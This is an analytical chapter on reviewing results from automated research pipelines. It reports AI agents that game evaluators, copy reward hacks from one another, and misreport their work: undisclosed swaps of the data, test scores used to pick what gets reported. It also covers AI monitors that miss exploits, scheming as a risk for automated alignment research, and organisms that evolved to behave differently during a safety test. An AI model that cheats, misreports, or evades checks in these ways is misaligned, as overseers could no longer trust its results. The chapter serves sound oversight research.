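A check can begin with the history of scores, since looking at it takes almost no effort. A sudden jump needs an explanation, and sometimes theory can show that the new score is false. One popular test problem asks for 26 circles that fit in a square of side 1 without overlapping and have the largest possible sum of radii. Their total area can't exceed 1, which limits the sum to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Any higher score must be false, including the scores of more than 10 billion that some programs have received.

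Without a theoretical limit on the score, people have to set a cut-off from experience. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that genuine programs for a data-broadcasting task scored at most about 0.01, while those that exploited the evaluator typically exceeded 0.015. The researchers learned this by inspecting programs, then discarded everything above 0.015. A cut-off like this would also discard a real breakthrough. One of AlphaGo's creators recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that in 2016 the Go program played a move so strange that professional players thought its operator had made a mistake. The move helped it win the game. Looking for jumps in the score also misses any exploit that raises it a little at a time.

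The next step is to run the winner on new data. A fresh sample of the same kind shows how much of the score was luck, but an exploit may still work on it. To catch an exploit, someone has to think of a shortcut that could explain the score and then build data on which that shortcut fails. For the mathematical task, this would mean using problems where the most common answer is wrong. The check misses any shortcut that nobody thinks of. The size of any drop in score also matters, because about 70 per cent of the honest runs in Prasad and colleagues' experiments did at least slightly worse on the hidden test too.

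Removing parts of the method shows where the gain comes from. If a three-part method gains 12 points and loses 11 of them when one part is removed, that part deserves the closest look. Wen and colleagues say their agents usually ran such tests themselves, but an overseer should repeat them on data the agents have not used. The test can mislead when two parts exploit the same flaw, because removing either one leaves the score unchanged. It also can't show whether the part that produces the gain is legitimate.

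A useful variant removes something the method is supposed to need. In the weak-to-strong study, one could replace the teacher's labels with random ones and retrain the student. A method that always picks the most common answer would score as well as before, showing that it learned nothing from the teacher. But Wen and colleagues allowed methods to draw on the strong model's own knowledge, so an unchanged score would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of an exploit.

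### Reading the code and the log

Reading the winner's code is the most direct way to check whether the program skips its work or interferes with its evaluator. It is less likely to catch a program that exploits patterns in the data, because the code may look ordinary. For instance, picking the most common answer can exploit such a pattern, but it is also a standard way to combine several attempts at a problem, so the reviewer has to know the data as well as the code.

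*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a pipeline that makes this code reading part of the search. After the evaluator scores a program, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. A program that fails this check cannot become a parent of later ones.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the 26-circle problem. In the two configurations that used GPT-5.2-Codex, the checking agent flagged 7.8 and 16.6 per cent of programs. It flagged none from the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The researchers conclude that stronger models exploit evaluators more, but two models and two runs of each configuration on a single task are weak evidence for a general rule.

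The check also uses tokens that could generate more candidates. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it reduced the number of programs by about a quarter. With the weaker model, it found nothing, and the best results were slightly worse than without it. Ishibashi and colleagues say that the check improved the stronger model's results, but their final figures do not show this. In one configuration, the best valid sum of radii was 2.63599 both with and without the check. In the other, it was 2.63110 with the check and 2.63599 without. The runs without a check left exploits among the possible parents, and the researchers ignored scores above 3 at the end. That was enough for this problem, where false scores are obviously too high. A separate reader should be more useful where an exploit produces a believable score, but this experiment did not test that.

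When the candidate comes from a team of agents, the exploit may be in how they got the result rather than in the final code. For example, an agent that trained on the test data may hand in a normal-looking model. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI monitors find such steps in full logs. They collected 169 AI research logs that contained exploits, including logs from a task based on Wen and colleagues' study. A typical log had 264 commands, only one of which was part of an exploit.

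The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73 per cent of the offending commands on average, and about 30 per cent of the commands it flagged were not part of an exploit. The other seven models did worse overall. In 128 of the 169 logs, a language model had inserted the exploit into a run that originally had none, and real exploits may be easier or harder to find. Every log contained at least one exploit, so the results don't show how often a monitor would raise a false alarm about a run without one. If such a monitor flags nothing, an exploit is less likely but still possible.

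### Repairing the evaluator and rescoring the archive

If the winning idea exploits a flaw in the evaluator, the runner-up may exploit it too, and so may results that other teams have published with the same evaluator, so disqualifying the winner is not enough. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, found this problem when they prepared a set of published tasks for their own pipeline.

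Some evaluators did not check that an answer was complete. On a signal-processing task, where a program has to remove noise from a long series of measurements, a program that returned only two values scored 0.926. Other evaluators ran the candidate's code in the same process that calculated the score, so a program could change its own result. One program scored 200 million on a task where legitimate scores are below 1. On a third kind of task, feedback to the agent leaked information about hidden test data, which raised the best score from 0.153 to 0.201. A filter that blocked suspicious words in programs did not stop the programs from reading the hidden data.

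The repairs were mostly simple. Farahbakhsh and colleagues checked each answer against all the rules of the task, ran candidate programs separately from the scorer, and replaced the private data with an empty folder while each candidate ran. They then reran all five pipelines on the signal-processing task.

| Pipeline | Score with the original evaluator | Score with the corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
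| OpenEvolve | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| EvoX | 0.731 | 0.729 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.817 | 0.764 |
| CORAL | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| AgentDiscover | 0.926 | 0.795 |

The ranking hardly changed, but the difference between the best and worst pipelines fell from 0.28 to 0.07. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the remaining difference.

The corrected evaluator still rewards smooth answers, but the true signal is not especially smooth, so a perfect answer would score only 0.727. All five pipelines beat that score, so a higher score on this task no longer means a more accurate answer. Farahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and kept the formula so that others could compare results. A designer can find such a problem before any search by scoring a known correct answer and a deliberately useless one.

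After the evaluator is repaired, the whole archive needs new scores, which is possible only if the search log contains every candidate's code. Rescoring shows which candidate is best without the exploit, and which others lose points along with the original winner. It can't recover the candidates that the search would have tried without the false scores. If the exploit appeared early and many later programs descend from it, it is better to restart the search from just before that point. The new winner is still the best of many candidates, so its score needs the usual correction for luck. The repaired evaluator may also have flaws that no candidate has exploited yet.

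### Exploits that spread between agents

When agents read each other's work, an exploit can spread by example as well as by selection. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty visible test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test, but an agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed the faulty test or report the fault.

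Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams sharing a record of past submissions, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when they read that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and had not read it. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too.

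Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass a test that no honest program can pass.

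Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, and 82 per cent did if it had. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

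Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. The experiments made cheating unusually tempting because there was no honest way to pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They are therefore better evidence that cheating can spread than of how often it spreads in real research. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, where agents also shared their results, a monitor flagged only 2.4 per cent of methods for cheating.

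In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on small models can pass exploits to stronger ones. They also found that an exploit can survive when a system combines the work of several agents, so agreement between agents is a weak safeguard.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. It may also help to keep a complete log for people and a shorter one for the agents, listing only work that has passed. Nobody has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the agents' shared log stops them from spreading.

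### Whether it matters that an agent meant to cheat

Someone deciding whether to use a result does not need to know what the agent intended, because an accidentally inflated score is as useless as a deliberately inflated one. Selection can also build up an exploit that no agent planned. With Vesper's settings, the search chooses a parent from the top fifth of programs 70 per cent of the time, so a program in that group is about nine times as likely to become a parent as one outside it. If a model writes a program that accidentally skips the last few items and the evaluator doesn't detect this, the program may be fast enough to enter the top fifth, and later versions will inherit the mistake.

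Intent matters more for deciding what to do next. If the agent exploited the score by accident, repairing the evaluator may be enough. An agent that knowingly broke a rule may look for another opening after the repair, or hide what it is doing. In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, six of the seven agents showed signs of recognising the problem in at least 88 per cent of the runs where they exploited a shortcut. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate of exploitation only from 60 to 54 per cent. Li and colleagues, however, found in early tests that agents rarely exploited the evaluator when the instructions prohibited it. One possible reason for the difference is that editing a scorer is plainly cheating, while using a pattern in the data can look like ordinary statistics.

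An agent's written reasoning is some evidence of intent, but it can leave out what caused the behaviour. An agent may also have misread what the task allowed. In Vaid's experiments, agents that copied a cheat often cited its earlier acceptance as their reason, which suggests they took that acceptance as permission. The overseer should therefore read the task instructions as well as the reasoning before concluding that an agent set out to deceive.

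If the log shows that an agent knew it was breaking a rule, its other results need checking too. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 per cent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Replacing the agent after a cheat may therefore prevent some repeats, and it takes little effort.

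## Reviewing results when there are more than people can read

It can take days to read one winner's code, search its log and build new data to test it. A large pipeline may return hundreds of results, so people need a quicker filter to decide which ones to review this closely.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 ideas are sound, as in the earlier example of an approval panel. This time the filter is better than the panel, and passes 90 per cent of the sound ideas and 10 per cent of the unsound ones. It passes 9 sound ideas and 99 unsound ones, so only about 8 per cent of the 108 ideas that people must review are sound. If a careful check takes four hours per idea, they will spend 432 hours to find the nine sound ones.

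The calculation is simpler with odds, the number of sound ideas for each unsound one:

```
odds after = odds before × (share of sound ideas passed / share of unsound ideas passed)
```

The odds start at 1 to 99, and this filter multiplies them by 9, which gives 1 to 11. A second filter of the same quality multiplies them by 9 again if its errors are independent of the first filter's. If the two filters share errors, the second one helps much less.

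| Second filter | Sound ideas left | Unsound ideas left | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its errors are independent of the first filter's | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| It passes half of the unsound ideas that fooled the first | 8.1 | 49.5 | 14% |
| It makes exactly the same errors | 9 | 99 | 8% |

When sound ideas are rare, rejecting more of the unsound ones helps most. If the first filter passes 5 per cent of unsound ideas instead of 10, the share of sound ideas on its list rises from 8 to 15 per cent. If it passes every sound idea but still passes 10 per cent of unsound ones, that share rises only to 9 per cent.

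### Funnels from real projects

*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports the count at each stage of a pipeline built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI. The pipeline, also called CodeScientist, combines ideas from pairs of research papers, then writes and runs the code for an experiment. In this project, it used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to study AI agents in simulated environments.

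| Stage | Ideas left |
|---|---|
| Generated by the pipeline | about 2,000 |
| Chosen by a researcher for testing | 50 |
| Flagged by the pipeline as having an interesting result | 19 |
| Approved by at least two of three outside reviewers, who read only the papers | 13 |
| Still standing after a code review and an attempt to replicate the result | 6 |

The researcher sampled the 2,000 ideas until 50 seemed workable and different enough, and so may never have seen many of the others. The pipeline tried each of the 50 five times, and 41 per cent of the 250 runs finished. One interesting run was enough to flag an idea, so repeated runs made it more likely that an idea would be flagged by chance.

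In the last stage, one of the human authors read the code and logs and reran the experiments with more samples. This removed 7 of the 13 results the outside reviewers had approved. Three effects disappeared in the larger samples. In another case, the paper reported that an agent did better when it built a graph of facts about its surroundings and verified the graph before using it. The code built the graph, but the agent ignored it and chose its actions at random.

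Agreement among the outside reviewers did not predict which results would survive. All three reviewers had found eight of the papers sound and novel, but four of those eight failed the last stage, as did three of the five papers that the reviewers had passed with some dissent. The six surviving results were modest. One was that a model's confidence in its predictions about a simulated world had little to do with their accuracy. Jansen and colleagues call the six "candidate discoveries" because the code review may also have missed something.

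Even in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong, reviewers have more than one question to answer. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all listed as open in a public database. Gemini tried to solve them, and an AI verifier checked its answers before people did.

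| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Given to Gemini | 700 |
| Flagged by the AI verifier as possibly solved | 212 |
| Left after a first check by people | 27 |
| Addressed in a meaningful way | 13 |
| Solved by an apparently new argument that Gemini found on its own | 5 |

The team graded 200 of the flagged answers. It found 137 flawed and 63 technically correct, but 50 of the correct ones did not settle the question Erdős meant to ask. A proof checker would have caught the flawed arguments, but it could have passed many of those 50.

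For 8 of the 13 remaining problems, Gemini found a solution that someone had already published. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems were still marked open because they were obscure, not because they were hard. They say searching the literature was particularly difficult, and warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a published argument without crediting it. They later reclassified one apparently new solution as an independent rediscovery. We therefore can't treat 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, examines how the team in each such project chose its problems, who checked the answers and where the ideas came from.

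A newer and larger project shows how much the final count depends on how strict the last check is. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) had language models attempt about 3,800 open problems from research papers without human guidance. The system flagged 485 answers as promising, and the researchers estimate that 214 of them solve the problem.

For one group of 420 problems, the researchers counted only answers that they had checked carefully and that an author of the source paper had confirmed. Of the 41 promising answers in that group, 4 (10 per cent) met this standard, and for two of those the author had reviewed only the main idea. In the other groups, where the estimates rely partly on language models' assessments, the researchers counted 210 of 444 promising answers (47 per cent) as solutions. The groups also used different problems and models, and some of the 37 unconfirmed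 answers may be right, so the difference between the two rates does not measure how much too high the estimates might be. Anyone who adds the two kinds of count together should say so.

Nobody systematically reviewed the other 3,315 or so answers, and Zámečník and colleagues say that the screening may have missed useful ones.

### What reviewers need to see

The outside reviewers of CodeScientist's papers could not tell that an agent had ignored its graph, because only the code showed it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much difference access to the code makes. They tested two open-source systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, which also produces whole papers. Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models of that time, with OpenAI's o3-mini writing the code for The AI Scientist v2, so the failure rates may be out of date.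 The experiments are still a good guide to what to look for.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that no model could have been trained on it. Each item is a row of symbols in up to four shapes and four colours, and a hidden rule labels the row as accepted or rejected. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system under test has to develop a program that predicts these labels. Because the researchers controlled the rules, the data and the difficulty, they could design a separate test for each of four faults.

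One fault is choosing easy benchmarks. The researchers gave each system a list of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, under random names, and asked it to choose four. They repeated this 1,000 times per setting, shuffling the list each time. Of the Agent Laboratory runs that made a choice, 82 per cent took the first four datasets on the list, whichever those were. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels when the list left out the best known score for each dataset. When the list included those scores, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18 to 47 per cent.

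To test for leaks of test data into training, the researchers flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels at random. A program that had learned the rule perfectly could then score only about 80 or 70 per cent, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test labels. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory looked at the labels. But in 4 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97 and 100 per cent after replacing the supplied data with a small sample or with data it had made up. Some of the finished papers did not mention the substitution. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs and did not disclose either.

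To test for misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues supplied two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They then added errors to the test labels that made scores on one measure worse than on the other. Neither system consistently reported the measure with the better score, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first. The AI Scientist v2 reported something other than these two measures in 16 of 40 runs.

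The last fault is using test results to choose what to report, which makes the reported score too high for the same reasons that any winner's score is. In both systems, the internal scoring step that picks the most promising experiment has access to the test scores. The researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects, with the same ranking on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best experiment received the worst one. A scoring step that ignored test results would have made the same choices as before.

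| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each figure comes from 200 trials. After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results about half the time, and a reader of the paper would have seen only an excellent test score.

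Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could find these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked a language model (a May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash) whether each project had the fault.

| What the auditor saw | Correct answers | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| The paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

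With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. Adding logs and code improved accuracy on all four faults, most of all on leaked test data, where it rose from 45.5 to 80 per cent. That figure is less certain than it looks. Leaks and misused metrics were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers inserted those faults by hand and, for the leaks, edited the logs to match. They also told the auditor which fault to look for and did not test human auditors.

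If 100 of 1,000 projects have a fault, an auditor of this quality flags 78 of them along with 270 sound projects, so only 22 per cent of its flags are right. But only about 3 per cent of the projects it does not flag have the fault, compared with 10 per cent of all projects. With an auditor that sees only the papers, the share among unflagged projects is 9.6 per cent, almost the same as without an audit.

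Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any paper written by an automated research system. A reviewer inside an organisation can ask for more, including the number of candidates tried and the description of the method that the agent had to freeze before it saw results. The logs are often too long for a person to read, so a model will usually have to read them first. Model judges have biases, and some faults don't show up in logs at all.

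### Errors that survive review

Full access does not help reviewers with an error they fail to recognise. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue that automated research will tend to produce such errors. They focus on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents researches whether the next is safe. The plan's main product is an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, so their argument is about mistakes rather than sabotage.

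Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear standards of success. Others, such as judging whether we can learn anything about a large model from an experiment on a small one, have no clear standard, and people's judgement of them is systematically flawed. If people train agents on such judgements, or keep only the work they approve of, the agents learn to avoid the errors that people notice but have no incentive to avoid the rest.

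Suppose a batch of results contains 50 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. Their first reading catches 46 of the 60. Nine of the remaining 14 are subtle, so a second reading by similar reviewers would catch only about 5 of the 14. Review has made the batch much better, but someone who judges the batch by how few errors the second reading finds will overestimate its quality.

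The example shows that review leaves behind the errors hardest to find. It doesn't show that automated research ends up with more errors than human research, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that it could. They add that agents may make mistakes no person would make, such as giving a file a name that tells the model it is taking a safety test, and may come to rely on arguments that people cannot follow. Agents also produce work so quickly that reviewers may feel pressure to hurry.

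Bowkis and colleagues' other main argument is that people may combine results incorrectly. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Readers who treat the papers as independent will be far too confident in that conclusion.

Suppose the chance of scheming is one half before any research, and each paper's finding is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent findings would multiply the odds of safety by 3^10, reducing the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory all ten papers rely on is wrong, in which case a scheming system would produce reassuring findings as often as a safe one. Together, the papers can then multiply the odds by at most 10, and the chance of scheming is still about 9 per cent.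 An eleventh paper based on the same theory would change almost nothing. Work that cut the chance that the theory is wrong to 1 per cent would reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 per cent.

Shared errors can come from the agents' common training, human reviewers' shared biases, or standard methods. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of these connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are unknown. An agent could pick out a few key papers so that people have less to combine, but the conclusion would then depend on which papers it picked.

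### How strong the argument is

Human research has the same faults. Scientists write to persuade reviewers, share fashions and training, and sometimes agree on something false. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and give the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that most nineteenth-century physicists believed in without good evidence. They claim that these faults will be worse in automated research, and they support this with arguments more than measurements. They cite recent models that cheated on impossible coding tasks or lied about finishing them, but concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

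They also accept that science usually corrects its mistakes, because later work fails when it builds on a false result. They answer that a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. This answer is strong for safety assessments and anything else that cannot be undone, but much weaker for most of the pipelines described so far. If a scheduling program turns out to be worse than expected from its score, its users can go back to the old one.

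People may also be better at judging this research than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that much alignment research looks like normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating, though he expects some kinds to be especially hard to evaluate. CodeScientist's results suggest that how well people evaluate research depends on what they check. Reviewers who read only the papers let through seven results that one person could reject using the code and a larger sample.

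On some problems, a test fixed in advance can replace the reviewer's judgement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) selected 68 open problems before any model tried them, allowed $300 of computing for each, and accepted only solutions that passed formal verification, so nobody had to decide whether a proof was convincing. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems. Similarly, in Anthropic's August 2026 study of ten alignment failures, benchmarks scored the agents' methods, so a persuasive explanation could not improve a method's score.

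Chen and colleagues, who ran that study, cite the argument by Bowkis and colleagues and say that their own results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also note that people have to adapt the benchmarks to each model because the tasks become too easy as models improve. A fixed test therefore still depends on judgement, but people make that judgement once, with plenty of time, instead of hurriedly for each result. The drawback is that any flaw in the test affects every result.

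### Choosing what to read

Reviewers who can read only 40 of 1,000 results should choose most of them by risk. A simple measure of risk is the chance that a result is wrong multiplied by the loss from relying on it if it is. A result with a 30 per cent chance of being wrong that would waste one day has an expected loss of 0.3 days. A result with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong that would waste 100 days has an expected loss of 2 days, so reviewers should read it first, even though it is more likely to be right.

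By this measure, anything that many other results depend on ranks near the top. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if agents start inventing their own metrics, a flaw in one will affect all the work that optimises it. A team can record which datasets, tests and assumptions each result relies on, then see how many results would fail together. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a Bayesian belief network, a tool from safety engineering that links pieces of evidence in a diagram and gives each link a probability.

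Reading by risk does not show how common errors are overall, because the riskiest results are not typical. For that, reviewers need to read some results chosen at random. If a share *p* of all results is faulty, the chance that *n* random ones are all sound is (1 − p)^n. This gives the highest error rate that is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with finding nothing wrong:

| Random results read, all sound | Error rate could still be as high as |
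|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Finding no faults in ten results is therefore weak reassurance, though finding four would be a clear warning. The same table applies to rejected work. If mathematicians read 100 of Bolzano's 3,315 unflagged answers and found no solutions, the screening could still have missed about 100 solutions. Finding none in 300 would lower that to about 33. It is best to draw the sample after the run ends, so that agents can't focus their effort on the results people will read.

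A random audit counts only the errors that the auditor recognises. A team can estimate what share of errors reviewers find by planting known ones among the results. Bowkis and colleagues propose research in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another looks for them. Suppose a team plants 20 errors, and reviewers find 14 of them along with 35 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 70 per cent of the genuine errors, so there were about 50 and about 15 remain. If the agents' own errors are subtler than the planted ones, more than 15 remain. The team has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them afterwards.

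A more ambitious proposal, from Bowkis and colleagues, is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its success would determine the studies' score. People could then check the few studies carefully. The score would reward the studies for matching the original research, including any mistakes in it.

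### Limiting what reaches reviewers

Reviewers can also ask for less. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted this approach for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. The rules, which it calls experiments, are:

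- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must be human, give their names and take responsibility for the paper.
- Every submission is public.
- An author must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may both use language models, but must disclose it.

Under STOC's *Call for Papers*, reviewers need not read past the first twelve pages, and the committee may reject a paper without full review if its explanation is poor. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch a paper's video, but they may reject the paper solely because the talk is bad.

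The limit of five did not keep submissions within the expected range. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice the earlier number. If each paper received three reviews, the 99 committee members would have about 50 reviews each, though outside reviewers do some of them. A limit per person can't control the total when more people submit. ICLR, the AI conference, limited most authors to 20 papers for 2027 and first-time authors to one, and its submissions still tripled to 60,000. Both totals might have been higher without the limits.

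The equivalent for a pipeline is a limit on the total number of results sent for review. If a team can check 40 results thoroughly, the selection rule can send it 40 and the rest can stay in the search log. This protects the quality of each review, but which results get reviewed then depends entirely on the ranking, so the rule should pick some of the 40 at random.

The video rule would also be easy to copy. Before a result goes to reviewers, someone on the team would have to explain how it works and why it matters. This takes the presenter hours but can save reviewers from studying work that nobody understands. The rule tests only the presenter's understanding, since a person can clearly explain a false proof. It can also delay a correct result that nobody can explain yet. If a proof checker has confirmed the result, the delay may still be justified, because people need to understand a proof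 to build on it.

STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well the rules work. Letting everyone use language models could help reviewers keep up, and because submissions are public, reviewers can use the models without breaching confidentiality. The models will help less if reviewers use the same one as the authors.

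## Screening for dangerous or unplanned results

Reviewers who can read only 40 of 1,000 results mostly want to know whether those 40 are true. But a true result can be dangerous, and it may be among the 960 that nobody reads. A pipeline can create danger in three ways. Someone can change the score so that the search looks for something harmful. A search with a harmless aim can produce something harmful along the way. And the pipeline itself can gain an ability it lacked when people approved the run, especially if it rewrites its own code. Each of these needs its own precautions. For example, checking who uses a pipeline does not prevent accidents, and screening candidates does not show whether the pipeline has changed.

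### A drug-design score turned around

In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues published an experiment with a commercial drug-design program. A Swiss government laboratory had invited Ekins's company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak at a security conference about how such tools could be misused. The company's program normally penalized molecules that a model predicted to be toxic, but for the experiment the researchers rewarded predicted toxicity.

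In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins reports that the program, running on the company's own server, took less than six hours to produce 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents that were not in the training data, and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. Nobody made any of them. The researchers had changed only what the program searched for, so someone who reviewed just the generator would have seen an ordinary tool for designing medicines.

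Commentators disagree about how much danger this showed. The data scientist Chris von Csefalvay accepts that the reversal is easy and says that anyone in the field already knew it, but he considers the threat almost entirely theoretical (*A different shade of grey*, 2022). He argues that a weapon needs many properties besides toxicity, that the models could not reliably predict whether anyone could make a molecule at a reasonable cost, and that existing agents are already lethal enough. He expects regulation to slow medical research without stopping a determined state. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* adds that the obstacles that have kept AI from producing miracle drugs also make it hard to turn a predicted poison into a real one.

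Because of the winner's curse, many of the 40,000 molecules are also probably less toxic than their scores suggest.

Others are more worried. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Sarin shortcut* (2025) argues that controls on ingredients, rather than a lack of chemical knowledge, have kept amateurs from making nerve agents, and that AI is weakening this barrier. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, asked a group of experts to study AI. Their report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that AI models can in some configurations reduce the expertise needed to find hazardous chemicals.

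The two sides disagree mainly about the step from a computer-designed molecule to a weapon. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* identifies the experiment's actual finding as how easily someone can redirect a drug-design search and how much the search then produces, and neither side disputes this. The critics' reassurance also depends on a gap between designing a molecule and making it. A pipeline connected to an automated laboratory narrows that gap, so it needs tighter control over who can edit the score. At a minimum, a second person should approve each change, and the search log should record it.

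### Harmful by-products of harmless aims

A search can also cause unintended damage. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures. Many describe candidates exploiting an evaluator, but in some the damage went beyond a candidate's own score. In one project that used evolution to repair faulty programs, a candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to every candidate.

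In another story, from a 1997 university course, students' programs competed at a form of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program, which its creators wanted to win games, evolved to place its mark extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory and crashed when they tried to enlarge their record of the board to include the move. This was funny in a classroom, but crashing a hospital's computers in the same way would be an attack.

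The organisers picked these stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such results happen but not how often. Reading the code in advance would not have prevented all of them because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, it is well known in computer science that many programs have outcomes nobody can predict without running them.

One of the stories shows how a safety test can fail. Charles Ofria was studying how simulated organisms cope with harmful mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise anyway. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop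 reproducing, so they appeared dead during the test and reproduced quickly afterwards.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing. Repeating the test five times would cut that chance to about 3 per cent, but with 1,000 such organisms, about 31 would still get through. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each family line during normal operation and removing any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

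Although these organisms had no intentions, deleting the ones that failed the test was enough to favour those that behaved differently during it. Any hazard check that removes candidates from a search can have the same effect, so a pipeline also needs a check that never influences which candidates survive. People can use this second check to see whether the main one has stopped working.

### An attack that also helps defenders

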